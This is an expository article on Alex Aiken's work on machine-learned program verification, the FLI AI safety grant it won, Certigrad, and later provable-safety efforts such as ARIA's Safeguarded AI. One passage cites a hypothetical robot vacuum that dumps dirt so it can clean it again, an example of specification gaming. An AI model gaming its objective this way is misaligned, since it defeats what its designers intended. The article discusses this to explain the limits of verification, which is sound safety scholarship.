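# Alex Aiken and formal verification of machine learning as early AI safety research

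## Who is Alex Aiken, and how did he use machine learning to verify programs?

Alex Aiken is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on programming languages and on software that analyses other software. Much of his research concerns formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a system satisfies a stated property in every case the property covers. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, gave him one of its first AI safety grants, to verify properties of AI systems. Before that, Aiken and his student Rahul Sharma had used machine learning to find proofs about ordinary programs.

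Aiken earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and music from Bowling Green State University in 1983 and a doctorate from Cornell in 1988, according to his own page, *Alex Aiken*. He then worked at IBM's Almaden Research Center until 1993 and taught at the University of California, Berkeley, until 2003, when he joined Stanford. He chaired the computer science department when the FLI grant arrived and was still chair in 2018, according to his biography for the supercomputing conference SC18. He now also directs the computer science division at SLAC, the national accelerator laboratory at Stanford, and some of his recent work is on compilers and GPU code for machine learning. Stanford Bio-X, a biosciences institute where he is affiliated faculty, describes his interests as "detecting errors and verifying the absence of errors in software", and verifying their absence is much harder than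 detecting them.

### What a proof about a program needs

Testing does the first job by running the program on chosen inputs and checking the results. A failed test shows that the program has a bug, but a passed test covers only the inputs tried, and a function of two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs. A proof covers all of them because it uses symbols in place of specific inputs and is based on the program's text.

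Verifying a program means proving that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Programmers often write the specification as a precondition, which holds before the code runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. Specifications must be written carefully because an incorrect program can satisfy an incomplete one. For example, if the specification of a sorting routine requires only that the output be in order, a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

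Code without loops gives a verifier little trouble, since it can follow the effect of each line in turn. A loop may run any number of times, and no proof can follow every pass separately. The standard remedy is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before a loop starts and after every pass through it. In the logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969, an invariant has to meet three conditions before it proves anything about the loop:

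1. The precondition implies the invariant.
2. If the invariant holds and the loop makes one more pass, the invariant still holds.
3. When the loop stops, the invariant implies the postcondition.

The first two form an ordinary proof by induction. Most candidates fail the third. For example, "x is a number" stays true on every pass of almost any loop but proves nothing of interest, so a useful invariant has to be strong as well as true. No algorithm can find one for every program, because the general problem is undecidable.

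Checking a candidate invariant is easier than finding one. A verifier can do it with a constraint solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical or arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. To check the first condition, that the precondition implies the invariant, the verifier uses the solver to search for a state in which the precondition holds and the invariant fails. If no such state exists, the implication is proved; otherwise, the solver returns the state as a counterexample. Sharma and Aiken used Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research. The main alternative to a solver is a proof assistant, such as Lean, which is software in which people write programs, theorems and proofs, and which checks every proof step. Proof assistants can handle much more of mathematics than solvers can, but a person or another program has to supply the proof.

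### Guessing from runs, checking with a solver

Sharma and Aiken's idea was to have a learning algorithm find invariants and leave the solver to check them. A tool can log the variables' values each time a running program reaches the top of the loop. An invariant must fit all such states, including those nobody has observed, and learning algorithms are built to generalise from a sample to unseen cases. Sharma and Aiken developed the idea in five papers between 2012 and 2014, four of them with Aditya Nori of Microsoft Research India.

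The cleanest case is an invariant made of polynomial equations, which Sharma, Gupta and colleagues treated in *A Data Driven Approach for Algebraic Loop Invariants* (2013). Their own example, with the names of the two variables exchanged, is a loop that starts at x = 0, y = 0 and on each pass sets x := x + 1 and then y := y + x. Three passes give four states. The method writes each state as a row of a table, with one column for every term that might appear in the equation. The user sets the highest degree allowed. With degree 2 there are six possible terms, but four of them are enough to show the method:

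| State (x, y) | 1 | x | y | x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 3) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| (3, 6) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

If the invariant has the form a + bx + cy + dx² = 0, the coefficients must satisfy this equation on every row. (In linear algebra, the lists of coefficients that satisfy it make up the null space of the table.) The first row gives a = 0. The second gives b + c + d = 0 and the third 2b + 3c + 4d = 0, so b = d and c = −2d. These values also satisfy the fourth row. The only possible equation, up to a constant factor, is therefore x − 2y + x² = 0, or 2y = x² + x.

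So far this is a pattern in four data points. The solver proves it. At the start, both sides of the equation are 0. Now suppose 2y = x² + x at the top of some pass. The pass replaces x by x + 1 and y by y + x + 1, so the new value of 2y is x² + x + 2x + 2, which equals (x + 1)² + (x + 1). The equation still holds after that pass, so it holds after any number of passes.

With less data, the guess would be wrong. If the program had made only one pass, the log would contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), and y = x and x² = x would fit both states perfectly. The solver refutes this guess because one pass from (1, 1) leads to (2, 3), where y is not x. That state becomes a new row in the table, and the learner fits again. The method can use an unreliable learner because the solver accepts only what it has proved, so a wrong guess leads to another round and can never end up in a proof.

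Sharma and colleagues prove that whatever this procedure returns is an invariant, as long as the solver is sound. They also prove that it stops after at most as many rounds as the table has columns, because each counterexample adds a row that is not a linear combination of the earlier rows, and a table with n columns can have at most n such rows. This second result assumes a solver that always reaches an answer. No such solver can exist for integer arithmetic with multiplication, so in practice the bound depends on whether Z3 can solve the queries it gets.

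On 16 benchmark programs from earlier papers, with between 10 and 362 logged states each, the procedure's first guess was already an invariant, and the slowest program took 0.914 seconds. For one program, an integer division routine, the procedure found only the trivial invariant "true" when it treated the variables as integers. When it treated them as real numbers, it found the equation that an earlier tool had reported. That equation is guaranteed to remain true after a pass of the loop only over the reals, so a tool that treats integers as reals can report an invariant that is false for the actual program. The benchmarks were all small, and Sharma and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the running times.

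### Learning from bad states

The equation method learns only from states that the program reaches. Because it ignores the specification, it may return an invariant that is true but too weak to prove the specification. The fix is to also learn from bad states, meaning states from which the program would violate its specification if it continued. An invariant strong enough for the proof is true of every reachable state and false of every bad one, so finding such an invariant is binary classification, a standard machine learning task.

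Sharma, Nori and Aiken (2012), in *Interpolants as Classifiers*, used a support vector machine, an algorithm that separates two sets of labelled points with a straight boundary, leaving the widest possible gap on either side. One of their programs counts x and y up together any number of times, then counts both down until x is zero, and reports an error if y is not zero. If each loop runs at most once, the reachable states between the two loops are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the bad states, which would lead to an error, are (1, 0) and (0, 1). No single line separates the two pairs, so the algorithm takes the bad points one at a time and finds a line for each: 2y = 2x + 1 and 2y = 2x − 1. Moving both lines until they touch the reachable points gives x = y, so four data points are enough to find the invariant the proof needs.

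The guarantee is weaker than for equations. If the procedure stops, the solver has confirmed that the answer separates the two sets, but the procedure may never stop. The two sets also come from a fixed number of passes, so the answer (an "interpolant" in the verification literature) may fail later in the run. On ten programs of 8 to 22 lines, between 11 and 20 sample points were enough to get a valid separator at the first attempt, in about 0.02 seconds. This was a feasibility test, and the researchers translated the programs into formulas by hand. When they started from only two points, the learner produced 6x < y on one program. The solver accepted this at once, but it did not generalise. The solver's check was correct, but it covered only a single unrolling of the loop, not the whole run.

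In *Verification as Learning Geometric Concepts*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2013) closed that gap by checking all three of Hoare's conditions. They also changed the learner, because support vector machines handle "or" badly and many real invariants contain one. The new learner starts with many candidate lines through the sample points. It picks the line that separates the most pairs of one good and one bad state, then the line that separates the most remaining pairs, until every pair is separated. The chosen lines divide the space into cells, none of which contains both kinds of state, and the guess is the union of the cells that contain good states. With 1,000 samples and four variables, there would be about 10^12 candidate planes. Restricting the candidates to inequalities of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, which verification researchers call octagons, reduces the number to 24,000.

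This learner has a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, meaning that given enough independent random samples, it will with high probability output a statement that misclassifies few states. The statement will also be fairly short. If the simplest true invariant needs s inequalities and there are m samples, the learner uses at most on the order of s log m. Sharma and colleagues concede that their samples are not independent and that no one could build the perfect labeller the theory assumes. The theorem gives reason to expect good guesses, but the assurance that a program is correct still comes from the solver.

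They verified 18 of 19 C programs, each 10 to 120 lines long, with less than five seconds of learning per loop. The remaining program needed the notion of an even number, which no combination of inequalities can express, so more data would not have helped. Two of the successes needed some help. The octagon learner could handle one program only when its inputs were assumed to be positive. Without that assumption, it returned a separator with as many inequalities as there were input states, in effect memorising the sample. The researchers got the proof by taking inequalities with the right slopes from the easier version and adding them by hand.

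Machine learning researchers call memorising the sample overfitting, and Aiken, Nori and Sharma examine it in *Bias-Variance Tradeoffs in Program Analysis* (2014). Designers of program analyses had often found that a more precise analysis gave worse results. The paper explains this with a standard result of learning theory. A richer language of possible invariants can describe more programs, but it also contains more statements that fit the observed behaviour by accident. The paper measures richness by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that statements in the language can split in every possible way, and computes it for several of the languages that program analysers use. On this account, a restriction such as the one to octagons saves time and also removes many of the accidental fits.

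The last of the five papers, Sharma and Aiken's *From Invariant Checking to Invariant Inference Using Randomized Search*, appeared at the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2014, according to BibSLEIGH's index of his publications, *Alex Aiken*. The method generates candidate invariants by random search and again uses an invariant checker to determine whether each one holds.

All this work was about ordinary programs, and it had the usual funders for such research. The National Science Foundation supported both 2013 papers, and the Air Force Research Laboratory also supported the one on geometric concepts.

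### Language models as the guesser

A large language model can also guess an invariant from a program's text, without running the program. *InvBench* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested how useful such guesses are. Anjiang Wei of Stanford led the work, and Aiken is the last of its six authors.

In a 2023 evaluation, Kexin Pei and colleagues had compared the models' answers with the output of Daikon, a tool that reports patterns in test runs. Wei and colleagues object that Daikon's patterns may be false and that a literal comparison rejects correct answers. For example, if the model proposes a > 0 for an integer and Daikon reports a ≥ 1, the model gets no credit, even though the two statements are equivalent. Wei and colleagues therefore went back to using a verifier to judge the answers.

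Their procedure uses the verifier to check at the same time whether the proposed statement is an invariant and whether the specification holds if that statement is assumed. If both checks succeed, the program is proved to meet its specification. If the specification fails even under the assumption, the program is wrong, since an assumption can only remove possible executions. In every other case the result is "unknown". Wei and colleagues prove that the procedure never gives a false verdict, however bad the model's suggestion.

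They also measured a suggestion's strength by whether it made the proof faster. In one example, the goal is to prove that x never equals 145. The statement x > 0 is true in that program but doesn't help, while the statement that x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 is enough, because 145 leaves remainder 5. They compared the results with UAutomizer, a leading verifier that uses no language model, and counted the time the model took to write its answer.

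The problems came from SV-COMP, a standard competition for verification software. Wei and colleagues drew 113 that UAutomizer solves within 30 seconds and 113 that take it between 30 seconds and ten minutes. For each of seven models they recorded how often the invariant passed the check within UAutomizer's original solving time, and how often it sped up the proof:

| Model | Easy: passed | Easy: faster | Hard: passed | Hard: faster |
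|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.8% | 28.3% | 29.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 37.2% | 26.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.6% | 8.8% | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | 8.8% | 13.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 14.2% | 8.0% | 15.9% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.4% | 0.9% | 12.4% | 0% |

Even o3, the best of the models, sped up the easy problems by a factor of only 1.09 on average. Among the hard problems, 0.9% is a single problem, though in one such case gpt-oss-120b cut the time by a factor of almost 30. After fine-tuning on 3,589 synthetic programs, with invariants taken from UAutomizer's logs, Qwen3-Coder sped up 29.2% of problems instead of 8%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 8.8% to 22.1% when it had 16 attempts. Wei and colleagues also ran existing verifiers built around language models, and UAutomizer beat them all on every collection except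 one, which consisted of problems chosen because UAutomizer fails on them.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results had already changed by a later version of the paper, which renames the system Quokka and extends the test to 866 problems and nine models. It counts the problems that can be solved within a time limit with a model's help but not by UAutomizer alone. With a limit of 60 seconds, GPT-5.2 added 21 problems on one attempt and 25 with the best of eight attempts. With 500 seconds, the best of eight added only three. On a collection of problems that UAutomizer does not solve within ten minutes, Quokka solved 24 and LEMUR, the verifier for which the collection was made, solved 20 with the same model.

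Most of the remaining failures were timeouts, and Wei and colleagues inspected 50 of them by hand. Only seven of the invariants were false. In 19 cases the model had repeated the assertion it was supposed to help prove, and in nine more it had produced something trivial, such as a bound on a variable.

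## How was program verification presented as AI safety work in 2015?

In the first half of 2015, FLI invited researchers to propose work that would keep AI systems robust and beneficial, and received almost 300 proposals. On 1 July Max Tegmark, FLI's president and an MIT physicist, announced 37 winning teams, including Aiken's. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *And the winners are…* that they would share about $7 million over three years from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this. The winners' abstracts, which FLI collected in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, range from a code of ethics for AI researchers to a study of trading algorithms and financial crises.

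Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out the research agenda behind the programme. More than 8,000 people had signed an open letter in support of it. Part of the agenda concerns robustness, and it lists four fields of research, one for each way in which an AI system may fail to perform as desired:

- Verification: proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?").
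- Validity: making sure that a system that meets its formal requirements does nothing unwanted ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security: preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised people.
- Control: keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running.

Russell and colleagues write mostly about verification difficulties that ordinary software does not have. A robot acts in surroundings its designers only partly know, unlike a conventional program, which runs on a machine whose behaviour they know. If the system also learns, the available guarantees come from statistical learning theory and require unrealistic assumptions and very large samples. They mention "the standard problem" only afterwards, which is to prove that a program correctly implements, for example, the intended reinforcement learning algorithm.

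Aiken worked on that standard problem, implementation verification, which means proving that machine learning code correctly implements the underlying mathematics. Network verification instead means proving that a trained neural network's outputs have a property for every input in a given set. A bug-free training program can still produce a network that misbehaves, because the network's behaviour also depends on the data and the objective.

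Russell and colleagues give the standard problem only one sentence, but they expect verified low-level software to remove large classes of bugs from very capable AI systems too. They cite seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. They also hope to combine guarantees about components into guarantees about a whole system, but they concede that the formal theory for designing agents this way does not yet exist.

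### The argument of the proposal

Aiken (2015) made his case in the abstract of *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, dated 7 May 2015. The summary on FLI's grant page of the same name begins with the concession that the risks from future AI systems are "extremely hard to characterize". The argument therefore relies on three features that Aiken thought any AI system was likely to have, rather than on a particular account of how AI might go wrong.

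The system will be complex software. Taken alone, that is a reason to verify any large program, including a web browser.

It will also depend on advanced mathematics, "in both its implementation and justification". Anyone can check a sorting routine by seeing whether its output is in order. People can't check a program that computes the probability of a disease from symptoms this way, because they don't already know the answer. The reason to trust the program is a theorem about its method, which applies only if the code correctly implements that method.

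Finally, the system will be flexible and will "seem to degrade gracefully" when its code contains errors. This hides bugs, although it is a virtue in most engineering. A faulty learning program often still learns, only less well, and its developers can easily blame the data or the settings, whereas a faulty payroll program crashes or pays people the wrong amount, and they complain.

Aiken concluded that such systems are "all but impossible to verify empirically". He proposed stating the mathematical properties formally, proving that the programs have them, and keeping the proofs as part of the software. When a programmer edits a function, the proof assistant can then recheck every proof that depends on it, and a proof that now fails shows where the edit broke something.

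The grant text is the main record of what Aiken has said publicly about AI risk.

### Four algorithms and what "correct" means for each

To show that the method was feasible, Aiken chose to verify inference algorithms for probabilistic graphical models. These models are graphs that represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another. A small one might link "rain" and "sprinkler on" to "wet grass". An inference algorithm updates the probabilities in such a model after an observation, such as wet grass. The direct way to do this is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of values that fit the observation, but with 100 yes/no quantities there may be close to 2^100 such combinations.

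Practical algorithms avoid that sum in various ways. Aiken promised certified versions of four of these algorithms, each with a formal proof of correctness. He wrote that each algorithm has "a very different notion of correctness" and involves a different area of mathematics. The abstract does not define these notions, but the standard ones are as follows.

The Junction Tree algorithm groups the quantities into overlapping clusters and arranges the clusters in a tree, so that any quantity in two clusters is also in every cluster on the path between them. Each cluster sends its neighbours a table summarising what it implies about the quantities they share. Once these messages have passed along every link in both directions, each cluster holds the exact probabilities for its own quantities. The algorithm is correct if these probabilities equal the result of the direct sum, and proving this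 requires graph theory and the algebra of finite sums.

Gibbs sampling produces random samples by starting from arbitrary values and repeatedly redrawing one quantity at a time, using that quantity's probabilities given the current values of all the others. No single sample is right or wrong, so the algorithm is correct if a redraw leaves the model's distribution unchanged and the samples approach that distribution from any starting point. Both conditions are properties of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one.

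Mean Field replaces the model with a simpler one in which all the quantities are independent, then adjusts the simpler model one quantity at a time to bring it as close as possible to the original. The original quantities usually depend on one another, so the answers are usually somewhat wrong. A proof using optimisation theory can still establish that each adjustment is the best one available for that quantity, and therefore that the gap between the two models never grows.

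Loopy Belief Propagation passes messages between neighbouring quantities in a graph. Its answers are exact if the graph has no cycles. If there are cycles, evidence can travel round one and be counted twice, and the algorithm may never converge. If it does converge, the result is guaranteed only to be a stationary point of the Bethe free energy, a function from statistical physics.

Mean Field and Loopy Belief Propagation are approximate methods, so even correct code can return a wrong probability. A tester who sees one cannot tell whether a bug or the approximation caused it, which supports Aiken's view that testing is not enough.

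The system described in FLI's summary is more ambitious than four hand-written programs. It would take a probabilistic model, automatically generate the inference algorithm, and supply a proof that the algorithm obeys the laws of probability.

### A bug that leaves plausible samples

A model with two yes/no quantities, x and y, is enough to show how a Gibbs sampler can go wrong. Suppose the four combinations (x, y) have the probabilities in the first column of numbers below.

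| (x, y) | Model | After a correct redraw of x | After a faulty redraw of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.267 |
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.133 |

The sampler redraws x based on the current y. When y = 0, which has probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, x should be 1 with probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. When y = 1, which has probability 0.4, x should be 1 with probability 0.3/0.4 = 3/4. After the redraw, (1, 1) therefore still has probability 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3, and the probabilities of the other three pairs also stay the same.

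Suppose a programming error makes the sampler always use the probabilities for y = 0. The probability of (1, 1) becomes 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.133. The program doesn't crash, all four combinations still turn up, and their probabilities still add up to 1. But if the sampler keeps running with a correct step for y, x will be 1 in about a third of its samples instead of half.

The proof that a correct redraw preserves the distribution takes one line and covers every such table. The redraw leaves p(y) unchanged and picks x with probability p(x | y), so the new probability of (x, y) is p(y) × p(x | y), which is p(x, y) by definition. The faulty code gives p(y) × p(x | y = 0), which equals p(x, y) only if x and y are independent. The proof therefore fails for the faulty code, though the code would pass a test on a model where x and y are independent.

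The specification must also require that the samples approach the right distribution from any starting point, because a sampler that never changes anything also preserves the distribution.

The example also shows that "all but impossible" is too strong. With only four combinations, anyone can work out the true answer, and 1,000 samples would expose the error. Statisticians also have tests for larger models. John Geweke published one in 2004 that draws from the same model in two ways and checks that the results agree. Such tests are much worse at detecting small errors. If a bug shifts a probability from 0.5 to 0.501, it takes about a million independent samples for that shift to equal two standard errors.

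### Objections from inside the programme

Russell and colleagues explain how a verified system can still do harm. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The assumptions may be false in the real world, or the requirements may be wrong. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. A further proof cannot show that ψ is the right requirement, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition.

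Aiken's project largely avoids this problem because its specifications come from probability theory, where people agree on the right answer, but its guarantee is also narrower. A certified inference algorithm correctly computes what follows from a model even when the model is false, and it would work just as well in a system with harmful goals. In the agenda's terms, the project addresses verification but not validity. The best defence of it is that other safety work needs correct inference code. Even with a good specification for a whole AI system, a bug in that code could make the system violate the specification, and developers who saw bad behaviour would not know whether the goal or the code was at fault.

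IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, won a grant in the same round with a proposal that attacked proof-based safety directly. Its target was the hope of proving that an AI system that improves itself will remain benevolent. IDSIA's abstract makes three complaints:

1. Proofs rest on idealised assumptions that describe the real world inaccurately and incompletely.
2. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents a consistent formal system from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. A system that accepts a new version of itself only after proving it safe would therefore progressively lose trust in its successors.
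3. Finding a worthwhile change that is also provably beneficial takes either enormous foresight or an impossibly long search.

The complaint about assumptions applies to Aiken's project, but the complaints about successors and search do not, since a Gibbs sampler does not rewrite itself. A proof about a sampler may treat its numbers as exact and its draws as truly random, whereas a real computer rounds numbers and imitates randomness. The reply is that the assumptions in a formal proof are explicit, so engineers can check each one.

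IDSIA's own plan was to let a system change itself in small, reversible steps and keep the changes that experience supported. But experience is also a form of testing, so Aiken's point about graceful degradation applies here too. The system would keep a harmful change that had done well in every situation so far. The two projects differ mainly on whether it is worse to rely on a proof about an imperfect model of the world or on limited observations of the world itself.

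Open Philanthropy raised a different worry when it reviewed the programme after a year and a half. It had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that nominally address AI safety but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. This is a worry about funding, since a grant for such work adds nothing. Open Philanthropy named no project, so its comment is not evidence about Aiken's. In general, relying on existing expertise is not a defect in a safety project, because a proof is equally valid whatever its author worked on before. Open Philanthropy also counted it as a benefit that the programme had led AI researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they could do for safety.

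### From verified components to guaranteed safe AI

Aiken proposed proofs about components, but by 2024 some researchers wanted proofs about whole AI systems and their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell and Tegmark, describes three things needed for such proofs. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This approach has the same form as the 2015 formula, with the assumptions φ expanded into a detailed model of the world.

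Dalrymple ran Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this idea, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

Tegmark has proposed another version in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. Developers would use their most powerful neural networks to learn new algorithms and knowledge, extract these into formally verified software, and deploy that software instead of the networks. People would then have to trust code rather than a network, and proofs like Aiken's apply to code. The proposal depends on Tegmark's conjecture that as a network becomes more intelligent, a larger share of its knowledge can be put into code.

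Critics have mostly objected to the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not physical things, and that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model well enough for strong guarantees. Supporters can answer that a guarantee need not be a certainty. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives an example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. This is a more modest claim, but the limit's reliability still depends on the accuracy of the world model.

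ARIA has since changed course. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had advanced too fast for the original plan, so ARIA would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its verification tools and would broaden the tools instead. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that this moved £18 million into tooling. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and on its *Safeguarded AI* page ARIA says that its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available had proved false. These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and politics, so the change does not settle whether anyone could prove a whole AI system safe.

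The £59 million programme, due to end in late 2027, now builds open-source tools for AI agents that write formal proofs, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann points to earlier work by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Verification was hard to extend because proofs took far more effort as systems grew, but AI is now removing much of that effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) reports that the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz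 project. OSS-Fuzz constantly runs such software on automatically generated inputs, so these bugs had survived unusually heavy testing. This is good evidence for Aiken's distrust of tests, though it comes from ordinary software rather than AI systems.

Specifications remain a problem even though proofs have become easier to produce. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the field and thinks AI has made it mainstream, but he does not feel confident in a system just because it is "formally verified". He writes that people mean many different things by the phrase and that verified systems can still have bugs. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. One part of ARIA's programme develops ways for people to check these.

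## What did the grant produce, and who verifies machine learning code now?

The grant most likely paid for Certigrad, a machine learning system with a machine-checked proof that it computes its gradients correctly. Daniel Selsam, then a doctoral student at Stanford, built it with his advisers Percy Liang and David Dill; Aiken is not one of its authors. Dill also worked on Reluplex, an early verifier for trained networks.

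In his thesis, *Neural Networks and the Satisfiability Problem*, Selsam (2019) wrote that he had received a research grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and he thanked Aiken for helping with the application. The paper on Certigrad, *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017), acknowledges support from FLI grant 2016-158712. FLI's page *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* lists him as the recipient of $100,813 but gives no grant number and lists no publications. An index of 225 papers by Aiken does not include the Certigrad paper.

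The link between that grant number and Aiken's project is therefore an inference, though a strong one. Both the project and the paper are Stanford work on machine-checked proofs about machine learning code, and Selsam says Aiken helped him apply. Aiken was probably the formal applicant, as the faculty member, and Selsam was probably the researcher. If so, Selsam may have contributed as much to the proposal's argument as Aiken did.

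The same grant seems to have also paid for work outside verification. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), another paper from Selsam's doctoral research, acknowledges grant 2017-158712, which has the same serial number with a later year. Open Philanthropy noted that FLI issued its multi-year grants as consecutive one-year grants, which would explain the change. The paper describes NeuroSAT, a neural network that looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Its training data labeled each formula only as solvable or unsolvable, yet it found solutions to 85% of 4,888 solvable problems of kinds it had not seen. When no solution exists, which is the case a verifier has to establish, NeuroSAT keeps searching indefinitely.

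### What Certigrad proves

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing it. Selsam and colleagues cite a case from Theano, a library then almost ten years old, to show how long a bug in machine learning code can remain hidden. One model's loss kept diverging during training, and Theano's developers agreed that a bug was the likely cause only after various experiments and comparisons with other systems. They had still not found it when the paper appeared.

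Certigrad handles models that draw random numbers as they run. The loss of such a model is an average over all possible draws, which a program usually can't compute exactly, so Certigrad estimates the gradient from samples. Its specification says that the estimates must be right on average. For every model and every parameter value θ that meet certain conditions,

expected value of the computed gradient = true gradient of the expected loss.

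Suppose a model draws x from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and its loss is x². The expected loss is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. To estimate it, a program can write x as θ + z, where z is random noise that does not depend on θ, and differentiate (θ + z)² to get 2(θ + z). When θ = 1, z = 0.5 gives 3 and z = −0.5 gives 1. Individual estimates are nearly always wrong, but their average is 2, as the specification requires. If the program treated the sampled x as a constant, it would return 0 every time.

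Selsam and colleagues had to express this equation in Lean, which then had no library of the necessary mathematics. They assumed the standard properties of real numbers and integrals as axioms rather than deriving them from first principles. These axioms included the rules for differentiating exponentials and logarithms. They also defined every probability distribution in two linked ways, as a mathematical object that supplies expected values for the proofs and as a procedure that draws samples when the program runs.

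### How failed proofs exposed bugs

The paper explains the method with softplus, the function log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer writes 1/(1 + eˣ) for its derivative and tries to prove this correct. Lean applies the known rules of differentiation, and the programmer is left with the goal

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

This is false for most x, so the proof cannot be completed. The right-hand side is the formula the program should have used. A test could easily miss the mistake, for example by checking only x = 0, where both formulas give 0.5. At x = 2, the wrong formula gives 0.119 and the right one gives 0.881.

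The researchers built Certigrad itself in a similar way, starting with a placeholder that always returned zero and using the unfinished proof to work out what each part of the program had to do. This gave them a simple, slow version with a proof. They then wrote a faster version that stores intermediate results for reuse, and tried to prove that it was equivalent to the slow one. The new code was short but contained two mistakes, one conceptual and one syntactic. While attempting the proof, they found both mistakes and saw how to fix them.

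It also exposed gaps in the specification. The theorem holds only if, for example, every node in the model has a unique identifier and certain functions are differentiable for every random draw. Because a user's model might break these conditions, Selsam and colleagues wrote a program that tries to prove that a given model meets them.

They used Certigrad to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a few random quantities and then reconstruct the data. They trained the model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and did the same in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. The loss fell at the same rate in both, and Certigrad took only 7% longer per pass through the data. Lean checks the proof once, during development, so the proof doesn't add to the running time.

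### What the proof leaves out

The theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Selsam and colleagues accept that replacing real numbers with floating-point numbers technically invalidates the specification. They argue that numerical analysts understand rounding errors well, and that these errors differ from the mathematical mistakes Certigrad is meant to exclude. Certigrad also relies on Eigen, an ordinary C++ library, for matrix arithmetic, and the theorem applies only if Eigen computes what the proof assumes.

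The proof also relies on its axioms, and a single false one can make anything provable. The paper's example is the rule x/x = 1 without the condition that x is not zero, which implies that 0 = 1. The first draft of Certigrad had unsound axioms because the researchers left out conditions about which functions have integrals. They later restored the conditions, which added two assumptions to the theorem but required no change to the program.

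A gradient estimator that meets this specification can still be a poor one, because the specification concerns only its average. In the example with loss x², the estimate x²(x − θ) also averages 2θ, but at θ = 1 its variance is 30, compared with 4 for the first estimate, so it needs 7.5 times as many samples for the same accuracy. The theorem also doesn't cover what a trained model does, because it concerns implementation verification rather than network verification.

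None of the four inference algorithms in the proposal appears in Certigrad. The closest is Mean Field, since a variational autoencoder also approximates a complicated distribution with a simpler one, but Certigrad's theorem is about gradients, not Mean Field's updates. Selsam and colleagues did show that the proposed method works for one notion of correctness, though the proposal had promised four. They wrote a library of formal mathematics, stated a specification and proved that a usable program meets it.

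### Checking rewritten networks

Aiken's later research is relevant to some of the same gaps, though it continues work he began before 2015. That work includes superoptimisation, in which a program searches for faster code that does the same job.

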